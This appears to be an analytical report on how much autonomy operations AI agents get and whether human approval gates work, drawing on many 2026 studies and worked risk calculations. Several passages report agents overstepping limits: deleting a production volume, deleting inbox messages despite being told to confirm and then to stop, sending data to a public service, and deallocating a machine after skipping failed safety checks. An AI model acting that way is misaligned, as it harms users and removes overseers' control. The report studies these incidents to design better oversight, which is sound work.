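*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that operate networks and IT services, and describes four levels of autonomy. A copilot searches for information and summarises it. An analyst runs diagnostic queries and supports its conclusion with evidence. A planner drafts changes and may make some of them with approved tools. A closed-loop controller continuously detects faults, repairs them and confirms the recovery.

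Bilal and colleagues treat each autonomy level as a contract with five parts: the tools the agent may use, the evidence it must collect, the checks it can't bypass, the procedures for rollout, rollback and record-keeping, and its budgets for time, cost and risk. A contract for the retailer's agent might let it roll back only the payment service. The agent would first have to read the current release number and pass a dry run. It would then start with one server and stop after ten minutes if payments had not recovered. The contract is more useful to an engineer than a level number because it lists what the company has to build before it grants the agent this authority.

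*Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes a prototype with simpler autonomy settings. Its agents help dispatchers at an Eramet mining site find out, for example, why production has fallen. Under "suggestion", the agent proposes an action and the dispatcher decides. Under "approval", the agent acts once the dispatcher agrees. Under "automatic", it may take only reversible actions from a list authorised in advance. The company can choose a setting for each class of scenario and for each agent.

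The three schemes correspond roughly as follows:

| What the agent may do | Google's level | Rung for operations agents | Mine's setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate and suggest | L1 | Copilot or analyst | Suggestion |
| Act after a person approves | L2 | Planner | Approval |
| Act alone within set limits | L3 | Closed-loop controller, and possibly planner | Automatic |
| Handle unfamiliar incidents alone | L4 | None | None |

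The largest disagreement is about the highest autonomy level. Google's L4 gives the agent a wider choice of actions, while Bilal and colleagues want a closed-loop controller limited to a very narrow set of actions, with automatic rollback. Their version is easier to defend because a company can thoroughly test ten permitted actions but not every response an agent might invent.

The mining prototype sends safety-critical and irreversible actions to a dispatcher, but only the autonomy settings currently enforce this. Guerin and colleagues have specified an independent layer of safety rules, but it is not yet active, so a wrong setting could let a dangerous action through. They tested the prototype for 12 weeks and give details of four queries, all requests for analysis. They report no controlled evaluation of safety or performance.

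Published evidence is also thin for agents that make changes. Bilal and colleagues searched for work published up to 28 August 2026 and found 13 operational systems that used language models: one copilot, seven analysts and five planners. None demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent safeguards. Four of the five planners had been through only controlled tests, and no study evaluated the whole sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. Companies may have better evidence that they don't publish. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that some systems are described only in engineering reports or not at all.

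Bilal and colleagues also propose a way to adjust autonomy for each change:

risk = α × blast radius + β × novelty + γ × (1 − test coverage)

Novelty measures how far a change departs from changes known to be safe. Test coverage is the share of the affected settings and behaviour that tests exercise. The weights α, β and γ determine how much each part counts. If the risk exceeds the limit for a rung, the agent can't make the change at that rung, so poor test coverage reduces its autonomy.

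Suppose the retailer measures each factor from 0 to 1 and chooses weights of 0.4 for blast radius, 0.2 for novelty and 0.4 for missing test coverage. Restarting one of 50 servers has a blast radius of 0.02. If the restart is routine, with a novelty of 0, and tests cover 95% of what it affects, the risk is 0.028. After a new release changes how the server starts, novelty might rise to 0.5 and coverage fall to 40%. The risk would then be 0.348, which is above a limit of 0.1, so the agent would need approval.

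Because the three parts are added together, a low value for one can hide a high value for another. With these weights, a familiar and fully tested change to all 50 servers scores 0.4, only slightly more than the unfamiliar restart of one server. The retailer should also set a separate limit on blast radius that applies however well a change has been tested.

### What companies allow

Most agents in use seem to work under close supervision. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people who build agents. The survey received 306 valid responses, and the paper analyses the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

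A limit on the number of steps an agent can take gives people a chance to catch an early error before the agent builds on it. It does little to reduce the damage from any one step. For example, the agent at PocketOS deleted the production volume with one command. A business that limits the number of steps should also restrict what each step can change.

At one of the companies interviewed, the operations agent can only read production data and write bug reports for engineers. At another, engineers carry out the agent's recommendations. Sixteen of the 20 teams had set out the agent's sequence of tasks in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, and that team kept the agent in a sandbox and checked its work before it reached production.

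Pan and colleagues also found that 15 of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected answers). These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. Those methods may be enough to improve an agent, but they make it hard to say how often the agent fails at a particular action.

The study covers agents in many fields, including finance and human resources, so it may include few that operate servers. Many respondents probably came from the researchers' professional networks. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025. They advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

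A newer survey suggests that companies are allowing more autonomy. TechTarget reports that Bob Laliberte, an analyst at TheCube Research, asked 330 IT professionals in May 2026 how they used AI in networking decisions. Of these, 28.5% let AI act autonomously, 60% used its recommendations with automation that a person triggers, 10% used it only for recommendations, and 1.2% used it only for alerts. In Laliberte's earlier surveys, the answers were usually about 20% alerts, 60% recommendations and 20% autonomous actions.

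The share reporting autonomous actions therefore rose by about 8.5 percentage points, while the use of AI for alerts alone almost disappeared. The most common arrangement resembles Google's L2. But the 28.5% figure doesn't show how much those systems are allowed to do, because a company that lets AI reroute traffic around one failed cable could give the same answer as one whose AI manages the entire network.

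When Laliberte asked about the biggest barrier to autonomous action, 59.7% of respondents chose trust or the time needed to validate the technology. CNCF's *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap*, a practitioner's account of an industry event in Bengaluru, similarly reports that almost every team there was partway between AI that assists and AI that acts alone, and that none was entirely sure what would justify going further.

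### How many clean runs are enough

Google lets an agent move above L2 in a particular scenario after a sustained, statistically significant success rate in tests. The tests compare the agent's proposals with repairs that human experts have confirmed as correct, which Google calls "Golden" data. A proposal must match exactly, down to the program and version, so a vague suggestion to "rollback" gets no credit. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say what success rate Google requires. A business has to choose its own, starting with the failure rate it can accept.

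Suppose an action fails with probability p each time, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would give such a clean record only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

To claim with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a business needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. This estimate uses what statisticians call the rule of three, which divides 3 by the maximum failure rate (3 / 0.001). The exact equation gives 2,995.

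A short clean record is weak evidence for giving an agent more autonomy. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. That figure is an upper limit rather than a likely rate. If we assume at the start that every failure rate is equally likely, the chance of a failure on the eleventh run is about 8.3%. But few companies would let an agent restart payment servers without approval if it had even an 8.3% chance of failure.

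Different actions need different amounts of evidence. In this invented example, the retailer will accept an expected loss of €10 each time the agent acts alone. Dividing €10 by the cost of a mistake gives the acceptable failure rate, and the equation above gives the number of clean runs:

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Acceptable failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one server | €200 | 5% | 59 |
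| Roll back one server | €1,000 | 1% | 299 |
| Roll back all 50 servers at once | €50,000 | 0.02% | About 15,000 |

At 200 rollbacks a year, the retailer could collect 299 clean runs in about 18 months, but 15,000 would take 75 years. A smaller blast radius reduces the damage from a mistake, and it therefore makes it practical to test whether the agent is good enough. An average loss of €10 is the wrong test when a single loss could bankrupt the business, and in those cases the agent should keep asking for approval.

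A record with one failure can still support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, but the retailer would need more runs, about 4,700 in total. Two wrong choices in 400 rollbacks give an observed rate of 0.5% and a 95% upper bound of about 1.6%.

The bound also applies per action, and an agent may act often. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* gives the example of a 0.5% failure rate. Over 1,000 unattended actions, that means five expected failures and a 99.3% chance of at least one. A business that can tolerate only one failure a quarter should use that limit and how often the agent acts to calculate the failure rate it can accept per action.

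Testing more kinds of action makes it more likely that an unreliable one will pass by luck. If the retailer tests 20 kinds at 95% confidence and all of them are slightly too unreliable to qualify, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the 20 tests would keep that chance to at most 5%, but each claim of less than one failure in 1,000 would then need about 6,000 clean runs instead of 3,000.

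### Why a clean record can mislead

A record collected at L2 reflects both the agent's performance and that of the people who approved its actions. Suppose the agent proposes a wrong rollback 0.5% of the time and engineers catch four out of five wrong proposals. The record will show a failure rate of 0.1%. If the retailer uses this record to justify L3, it removes the engineers' review and the failure rate rises fivefold, to 0.5%. The retailer can avoid this mistake by also counting proposals that engineers reject or correct as failures.

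Model updates weaken the record because the old runs came from a different version. Pan and colleagues interviewed one team that keeps older models running for its operations agent because newer ones can break the agent's work. If a supplier replaces the retailer's model every three months and the agent makes 50 rollbacks in that time, no version will have more than 50 clean runs. Even if all 50 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 5.8%.

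The old record still has some value if the new version behaves similarly. Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents, which should reveal many changes in behaviour before they affect production. These tests measure whether the agent proposes the right repair, but they can't fully show what a wrong one would do to live systems. The reference answers may also contain errors. Engineers help create them by accepting, changing or rejecting suggestions from Google's software, so a plausible mistake that a tired engineer accepts may end up in the test data.

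Companies don't always know which version of an agent produced which result. CNCF describes automation in which the agent's instructions and the model version changed within days of each other, and nobody saved the information the model had received. To build a useful record, a business should save the instructions, the model version and the information the model received for each action, as well as the policies in force, the explanations the agent rejected, the action it took and the outcome.

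A long record can include few examples of rare situations. Suppose the retailer's agent has completed 3,000 restarts without a failure, but only 30 of them during sales. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1% for all restarts but about 9.5% for those during sales. The problem is worse if engineers usually take over difficult incidents, because the agent's record then consists mainly of easy ones.

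The rule of three also assumes that runs are independent. If the 3,000 restarts all happened during ten outages, many of them probably repeated the same decision under the same conditions. The record might then provide little more evidence than ten independent runs, and a failure rate of about 26% would remain possible. Counting each outage once would be more cautious, but it would discard some useful information about the individual servers.

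Some failures are hard to notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study that reports no harmful effects looked for them, and how many patients it followed for how long. The same questions apply to agents. An engineer may mark a rollback as clean after ten minutes, but an error in refunds may not appear for two weeks, so the retailer should wait at least that long before counting the run as a success.

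These difficulties suggest that some actions will need human approval for longer than Google expects. Google describes L2 partly as a short-lived stage for building trust, while Pan and colleagues think human involvement may remain a deliberate part of the design. Roy Illsley, an Omdia analyst quoted by TechTarget, expects companies to want people out of the loop because human involvement slows everything down. Google and Illsley may well be right about frequent, minor actions such as restarting a server. But a retailer that restores its main database twice a year will never have enough live runs to justify L3, even if the agent is excellent.

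### An outage at 3 a.m.

Suppose every payment at the retailer starts to fail at 3:00. The payment agent works at L2 and has a repair ready two minutes later, but the on-call engineer is asleep and doesn't hear her phone until 3:40. By then the outage has used 40 of the 43.2 minutes of downtime the retailer allows itself a month.

None of the three schemes above settles what an agent should do when nobody answers. Google's execution layer may even make the agent more dependent on people then, because it lowers the agent's autonomy level when production looks abnormal. That is sensible at a company where an engineer typically responds within minutes, but at a small retailer, an agent that works at L2 during the day may be unable to repair anything at night, when nobody is there to respond.

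The retailer can compare the harm from waiting with the harm from acting. In this example, the outage costs €300 a minute in lost sales. The agent could restart the payment servers one at a time, which has a 60% chance of ending the outage within five minutes and costs an extra €200 if it fails. It could instead restore the database from a backup. This has an 80% chance of ending the outage within ten minutes, but also a 5% chance of destroying orders worth €400,000. If neither repair works, the outage lasts until 3:40. The expected losses are:

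Waiting: 40 × €300 = €12,000

Restarting: 60% × €1,500 + 40% × €12,200 = €5,780

Restoring the database: 80% × €3,000 + 20% × €12,000 + 5% × €400,000 = €24,800

With these figures, the agent should restart the servers without approval but should not restore the database without it, so it needs L3 for the first action and L2 for the second, even in the same outage. Restoring the database would be better than waiting only if the chance of destroying orders were below 1.8%. By the equation behind the rule of three, the retailer would need about 165 clean restorations to show that the chance is that low. It can practise on copies of the database, but a copy may not have the fault that caused the outage.

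The cost of waiting can be used to justify too much risk. If lost sales were ten times as high, restarting the servers would still be the best option, but restoring the database would look better than waiting, despite the 5% chance of destroying orders. An agent might therefore restore the database if restarting the servers failed. An agent that made such estimates during an outage could justify almost anything by predicting a large enough loss. The retailer should decide in advance which actions the agent may take in an emergency, and exclude any whose worst result the business could not survive.

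It also needs a reliable way to confirm that nobody is available. For example, it could let the agent restart one server at a time if two engineers don't answer within five minutes. Separate software should call the engineers and time the wait. If the agent made that decision, a bug or an instruction planted in a log could give it L3 authority while both engineers were available.

If the restarts don't work, the agent should halt safely. It could close the checkout so that customers aren't charged for orders the shop can't record, provided the retailer has authorised this in advance. It should then stop making changes and keep calling for help. When AI Operator can't find a cause, it hands the incident to an engineer with its whole investigation, so the engineer doesn't have to start again. Gathering evidence for engineers can save a lot of time without giving the agent more authority. Papapanagiotou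 and colleagues report that dashboards that do this cut the average time to mitigate supported incidents by about 44%.

A person who answers may not know what to do either. The CNCF article gives a first-hand account of a 2 a.m. call with eight suppliers, each of which could see only that its own systems looked healthy. The cause was in a subcontractor's network data, which nobody had connected to any monitoring system. An agent with the same monitoring would have lacked that data too, and at L3 it might have started repairing something that wasn't broken.

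The retailer could also pay a second engineer to be on standby. If that engineer responded within ten minutes and fixed the fault immediately, the outage would cost €3,000, which is €2,780 less than the expected loss when the agent restarts the servers alone. But standby at €100 a night would cost €36,500 a year, so on these figures it would pay for itself only if the retailer had more than 13 such outages a year.

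## Human approval before an action

A standby engineer can prevent a bad repair only if she recognises it when the agent proposes it. The same is true of anyone at an approval gate, a point at which an action waits for a person to allow it. The case for approval gates rests on four premises:

1. The person sees the action before it takes effect.
2. She has enough information and time to judge it.
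3. She refuses it when it is wrong.
4. The delay costs less than the harm her refusals prevent.

All four conditions have to hold. If an engineer sees every action but approves by habit, the approval step adds little except delay. Her judgement, however good, makes no difference if the agent can act without asking her.

### Whether the person sees the action first

An approval gate needs a separate program that holds an action until somebody approves it, because an agent can ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

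An approval setting may cover less than the user expects. *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a 2026 analysis of five commercial agents, found that Claude sometimes used an automatic reviewer without notifying the user, even though the user had selected "Needs approval". In the paper's example, the reviewer allowed Claude to create an email draft. A draft does no harm, but a business should still test its approval setting by having the agent propose a harmless change and checking that nothing happens until someone approves it.

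*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for deciding whether a company's agents are ready for use, separates preparing an action from letting it take effect. In one of its cases, an employee asks a finance agent to pay a supplier $75,000. The employee may request payments, but company policy requires a finance approver for anything above $50,000. The agent can prepare the payment, but the payment software doesn't send it until the approver agrees. The software also records who asked, which rule applied and why it held the payment. The framework applies the same principle to an agent restarting a production server. Sure, an independent author, invented both cases, so they explain the design but don't show how well it works.

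### Whether the person can judge the action

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a command to run a script can look routine even if the script deletes a folder.

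A useful prompt for the retailer's rollback would show the current and previous releases, every change the rollback would remove, the number of servers affected and the result of a dry run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise recommends that prompts make an action's consequences and reversibility clearer. Software other than the agent should supply the facts in the rollback prompt.

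Including the agent's explanation in an approval request may not help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research finding that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. An engineer can quickly see how many rows a command would delete, but would find it much harder to check three confidently worded paragraphs on why the deletion is safe.

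The more approval requests an engineer receives, the less time she can spend on each one. Reviewing 10,000 requests at 30 seconds each takes her 83 hours. At five seconds each, it takes 14 hours, but she can't read a list of 40 changes in five seconds.

### How approving becomes a habit

In this invented example, an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. The reviewer stops 60% of the harmful requests and wrongly stops 1% of the others:

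Harmful requests stopped: 20 × 60% = 12

Harmless requests stopped: 9,980 × 1% ≈ 100

Share of refusals that were right: 12 / (12 + 100) ≈ 11%

The approver is fairly careful, yet about nine in ten of her refusals are mistakes. Each mistake has a visible consequence, such as a delayed repair or an annoyed colleague. When she is right to refuse, she may never learn that she prevented harm. Her approvals almost always turn out well, because only 8 of roughly 9,900 are harmful. She therefore learns to approve more and look less closely, an effect known as approval fatigue.

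Simple measures of performance can encourage reviewers to approve requests without reading them. The reviewer makes the right decision on 98.9% of requests. A colleague who approves everything unread would be right 99.8% of the time. A business that judged reviewers by their overall accuracy would reward the colleague, who would stop none of the harmful requests.

### What happens when people review agents

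Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions to study how people supervise agents. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that other organisations had built on Anthropic's models, but could examine each call only in isolation. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so Claude classified it.

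Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when necessary.

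This may work well for writing code, which programmers can test before they release it. In production, an interruption may come too late. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds.

The figures also have other explanations. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic also benefits commercially when customers let its agents work longer, and it uses the study to argue against rules that require approval of every action.

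*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial outside check on Anthropic's findings. The Stanford researchers collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who volunteered to share them. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic had reported. Anthropic had also found that the agent stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, the opposite of the Stanford result. The volunteers may not be typical users, but the disagreement is a good reason not to rely on the agent to ask for help.

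The February study doesn't report how often users approve individual requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports that they approve 97%. That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer in the example above would approve 99.8% of requests.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a separate model that checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

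The automatic reviewer missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those, about 5%. A business should not expect a tired person to catch most of what an automatic check misses.

These testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they were probably less careful than an on-call engineer. A 2025 survey of explainable AI studies found evidence of automation bias in nine and no evidence in four. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that matched their real work. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for production engineers, but the decline during a session should still concern any business that sends them dozens of prompts.

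Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. At approval gates, too, refusing often takes more effort than approving. The engineer can approve a rollback with one click, but if she refuses, she has to find another repair while payments keep failing.

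There is also evidence from real work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise over the same months, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient in general.

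However, the researchers had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, it was sensible to approve more of their work. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, found the same change in approvals but noted that the change may be too small to show up in simple statistics about the wording of reviews. The evidence that people approve out of habit is strongest in Anthropic's experiment, where the right answer was known, and weaker in everyday code review.

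### Whether the delay is worth it

The fourth premise depends on the cost of an error. Suppose each review in the example costs €1 of the engineer's time and each wrong refusal costs €50. Reviewing all 10,000 requests then costs:

10,000 × €1 + 100 × €50 = €15,000

She stops 12 harmful requests, so the gate saves money only if they would have cost more than €1,250 each on average. In the earlier example, a wrong rollback cost €1,000 on one server and €50,000 on all 50. Reviewing every request would lose money if all the harmful ones affected a single server, but would clearly be worthwhile if they all affected 50.

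If the reviewer became as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, she would stop only about 2.7 of the 20 harmful requests. Even if she never refused a harmless request, the approval step would be justified only if each harmful one cost more than about €3,700.

Asking the engineer about fewer requests makes more of her refusals correct and lowers the cost of the gate. Suppose automatic checks select the 500 riskiest requests, which include 18 of the 20 harmful ones. At the same error rates, she stops about 11 harmful requests and 5 harmless ones, so 69% of her refusals are right, and the gate costs about €740. She stops one fewer harmful request than before, but with a twentieth of the prompts she may well pay more attention and catch more than 60%. However, the two harmful requests that the checks miss go ahead without anyone seeing them.

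Companies that sell agents also favour this approach. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, while Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity identified approval fatigue as a core weakness of human approval.

Approval by an outside board delayed traditional software releases without reducing failures, according to research by DORA, a programme that studies software delivery. This evidence is second-hand, cited in a 2026 commentary, *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*. It doesn't show that such boards are useless, because companies with riskier systems may be more likely to have them.

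### Limits outside the agent

Microsoft argues for fewer approvals in its account of Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs problems in cloud systems. If every meaningful action needs approval, Microsoft writes, a person is still operating the system one click at a time. The company prefers limits that the agent can't change.

The agent's tools and the code it writes run in an isolated virtual machine, which by default can't connect to outside addresses. Separate software adds a credential, valid for one operation, to each permitted request, so the agent never holds the credential. The user's role determines which tools and data the agent can use. Microsoft saw the need for such limits when an agent that couldn't read a test screenshot sent it to a public text-recognition service. Under the new design, the agent could still try this, but the connection would fail.

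The invented example supports Microsoft's argument. Suppose outside limits block 15 of the 20 harmful requests. If the engineer still reviews everything else and stops 60% of the remaining five, two get through, compared with eight before. But she still wrongly refuses about 100 harmless requests, so only 3% of her refusals are now right. Good limits make harmful requests rarer, which makes the reviewer's work more monotonous. A business that adds limits should therefore also require fewer approvals.

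People who set fixed limits can't anticipate every harmful action those limits will permit, as another of Microsoft's incidents shows. An agent had to complete five safety checks before deallocating a virtual machine, which means shutting it down and releasing its computing capacity. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent found a similar case in its memory, where deallocation had been safe, and went ahead. It had valid authority, so credentials narrow enough to prevent the mistake would also have prevented the task. Enforcing a rule that all five checks must succeed would have stopped the agent, but someone would have had to think of that beforehand.

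An attentive engineer might have refused if the prompt had shown that two checks were missing. She might also notice that an agent's plan to speed up payments involves switching off a fraud check, even if no rule covers it. Human approval is most valuable when the harm depends on facts that the designers of the limits did not consider.

Microsoft accepts that it needs more than fixed limits, so it is building a separate guard to score each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. Low-risk actions would go ahead, and the rest would wait for a person's approval. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design. In production, the agent can currently read freely, but a person must approve every change, and deletions are blocked. Microsoft makes a good argument for fewer approvals but has not yet published evidence that its agent is safe with fewer.

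Automatic guards also make mistakes. In Anthropic's own experiment, its guard missed 11% of the dangerous commands. In a separate stress test of the same feature with an older model, summarised by besthub.dev, it missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. The tests used different tasks, so a business cannot assume either rate for its own systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

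### Approving actions, plans or policies

A person can approve each action, a plan of several actions, or a policy that covers future actions:

| What the person approves | Main advantage | Main weakness | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | She can see the exact target and effect | Frequent prompts lead to habitual approval | Rare actions with serious consequences |
| A plan | She can judge the aim and the order of steps | The agent may depart from the plan | Repairs with several connected steps |
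| A policy | She can decide without the pressure of an outage | The rule may not fit a later situation | Frequent actions with predictable effects |

People seem to read plans more critically than single requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another design rather than a safety concern. Microsoft warns that if a person approves only the plan, everything after it runs unchecked. For the retailer, separate software could compare each command with the approved plan and ask the engineer for approval again if the agent tries to change a different server.

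A user's past approvals are a doubtful reason for an agent to ask for approval less often. *Hedwig* (2026), a design for coding agents, can skip approval for low-risk plans if the user has approved most earlier requests. It still asks about certain serious risks, such as changes to security-sensitive files. But *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. A system that doesn't distinguish between them would relax its checks for users who have stopped reading the requests.

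Yan compared per-action approval, automatic review and user-written policies in an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People in the policy group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

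The policy group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% for people who approved each action and 54% for automatic review. Policies reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules.

The rules caused few of the failures. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent tried to act. The experiment compared whole designs, so it can't show why people with policies approved more. It also used everyday tasks such as email and shopping, and engineers might write firmer rules for systems they know well. But a policy that mostly requires the agent to ask still relies on people to approve individual actions.

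### Two approvals for irreversible actions

Sure suggests that some actions need approval from two people and that a company should never delegate others to an agent. In the invented example, one reviewer misses 40% of harmful requests. If a second reviewer is equally careful and decides independently, together they miss:

40% × 40% = 16%

Two reviewers who decide independently stop 84% of harmful requests, compared with 60% for one reviewer, but they also wrongly stop about 2% of harmless requests, compared with 1%. The benefit is much smaller if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and trusts it. If she stops only 20% of the harmful requests the first one missed, the total rises from 60% to 68%. Two people as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would stop only about 25% of harmful requests even if they decided independently, so adding a second reviewer doesn't make up for inattention.

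The second reviewer should therefore decide before learning what the first one did. *Trusting the Tool* reports that a similar method, in which people make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, reduces over-reliance. An engineer could write down which database she thinks the retailer can delete, then compare her answer with the agent's. This is too slow for routine restarts but reasonable for a permanent deletion that nobody needs urgently.

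In Anthropic's February study, Claude judged only 0.8% of agents' actions to be irreversible. At that rate, two people would have to review 80 of 10,000 requests, which is manageable. A business that makes many deletions or payments will have a higher share of irreversible actions, but it can reduce their number by delaying deletions.

### Testing whether approval works

If people approve proposals automatically, the agent in effect acts alone, whatever its settings, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026). An agent that officially works at Google's L2 may then be closer to L3. The paper recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. These records can reveal suspicious behaviour, such as hundreds of two-second approvals, but they don't show whether reviewers decided correctly.

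The same paper suggests measuring that by planting wrong proposals among the real ones and blocking them before they take effect. Suppose the retailer adds 100 such proposals to the 10,000 requests in the example, and the engineer stops 60 of the 100. She probably catches between 50% and 70% of proposals like these. The 20 real harmful requests would give a much less precise estimate, and it might take the retailer months to discover the ones she missed.

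The planted proposals also raise the share of her refusals that are right from 11% to about 42%, because she now stops 72 wrong proposals and about 100 harmless ones. The retailer should tell her the result of each planted test soon after she decides, so that she learns when her caution was justified. The tests also have to resemble plausible mistakes, such as a rollback that would remove a security patch. If she can recognise them from their wording, she may catch them all and still approve real requests by habit.
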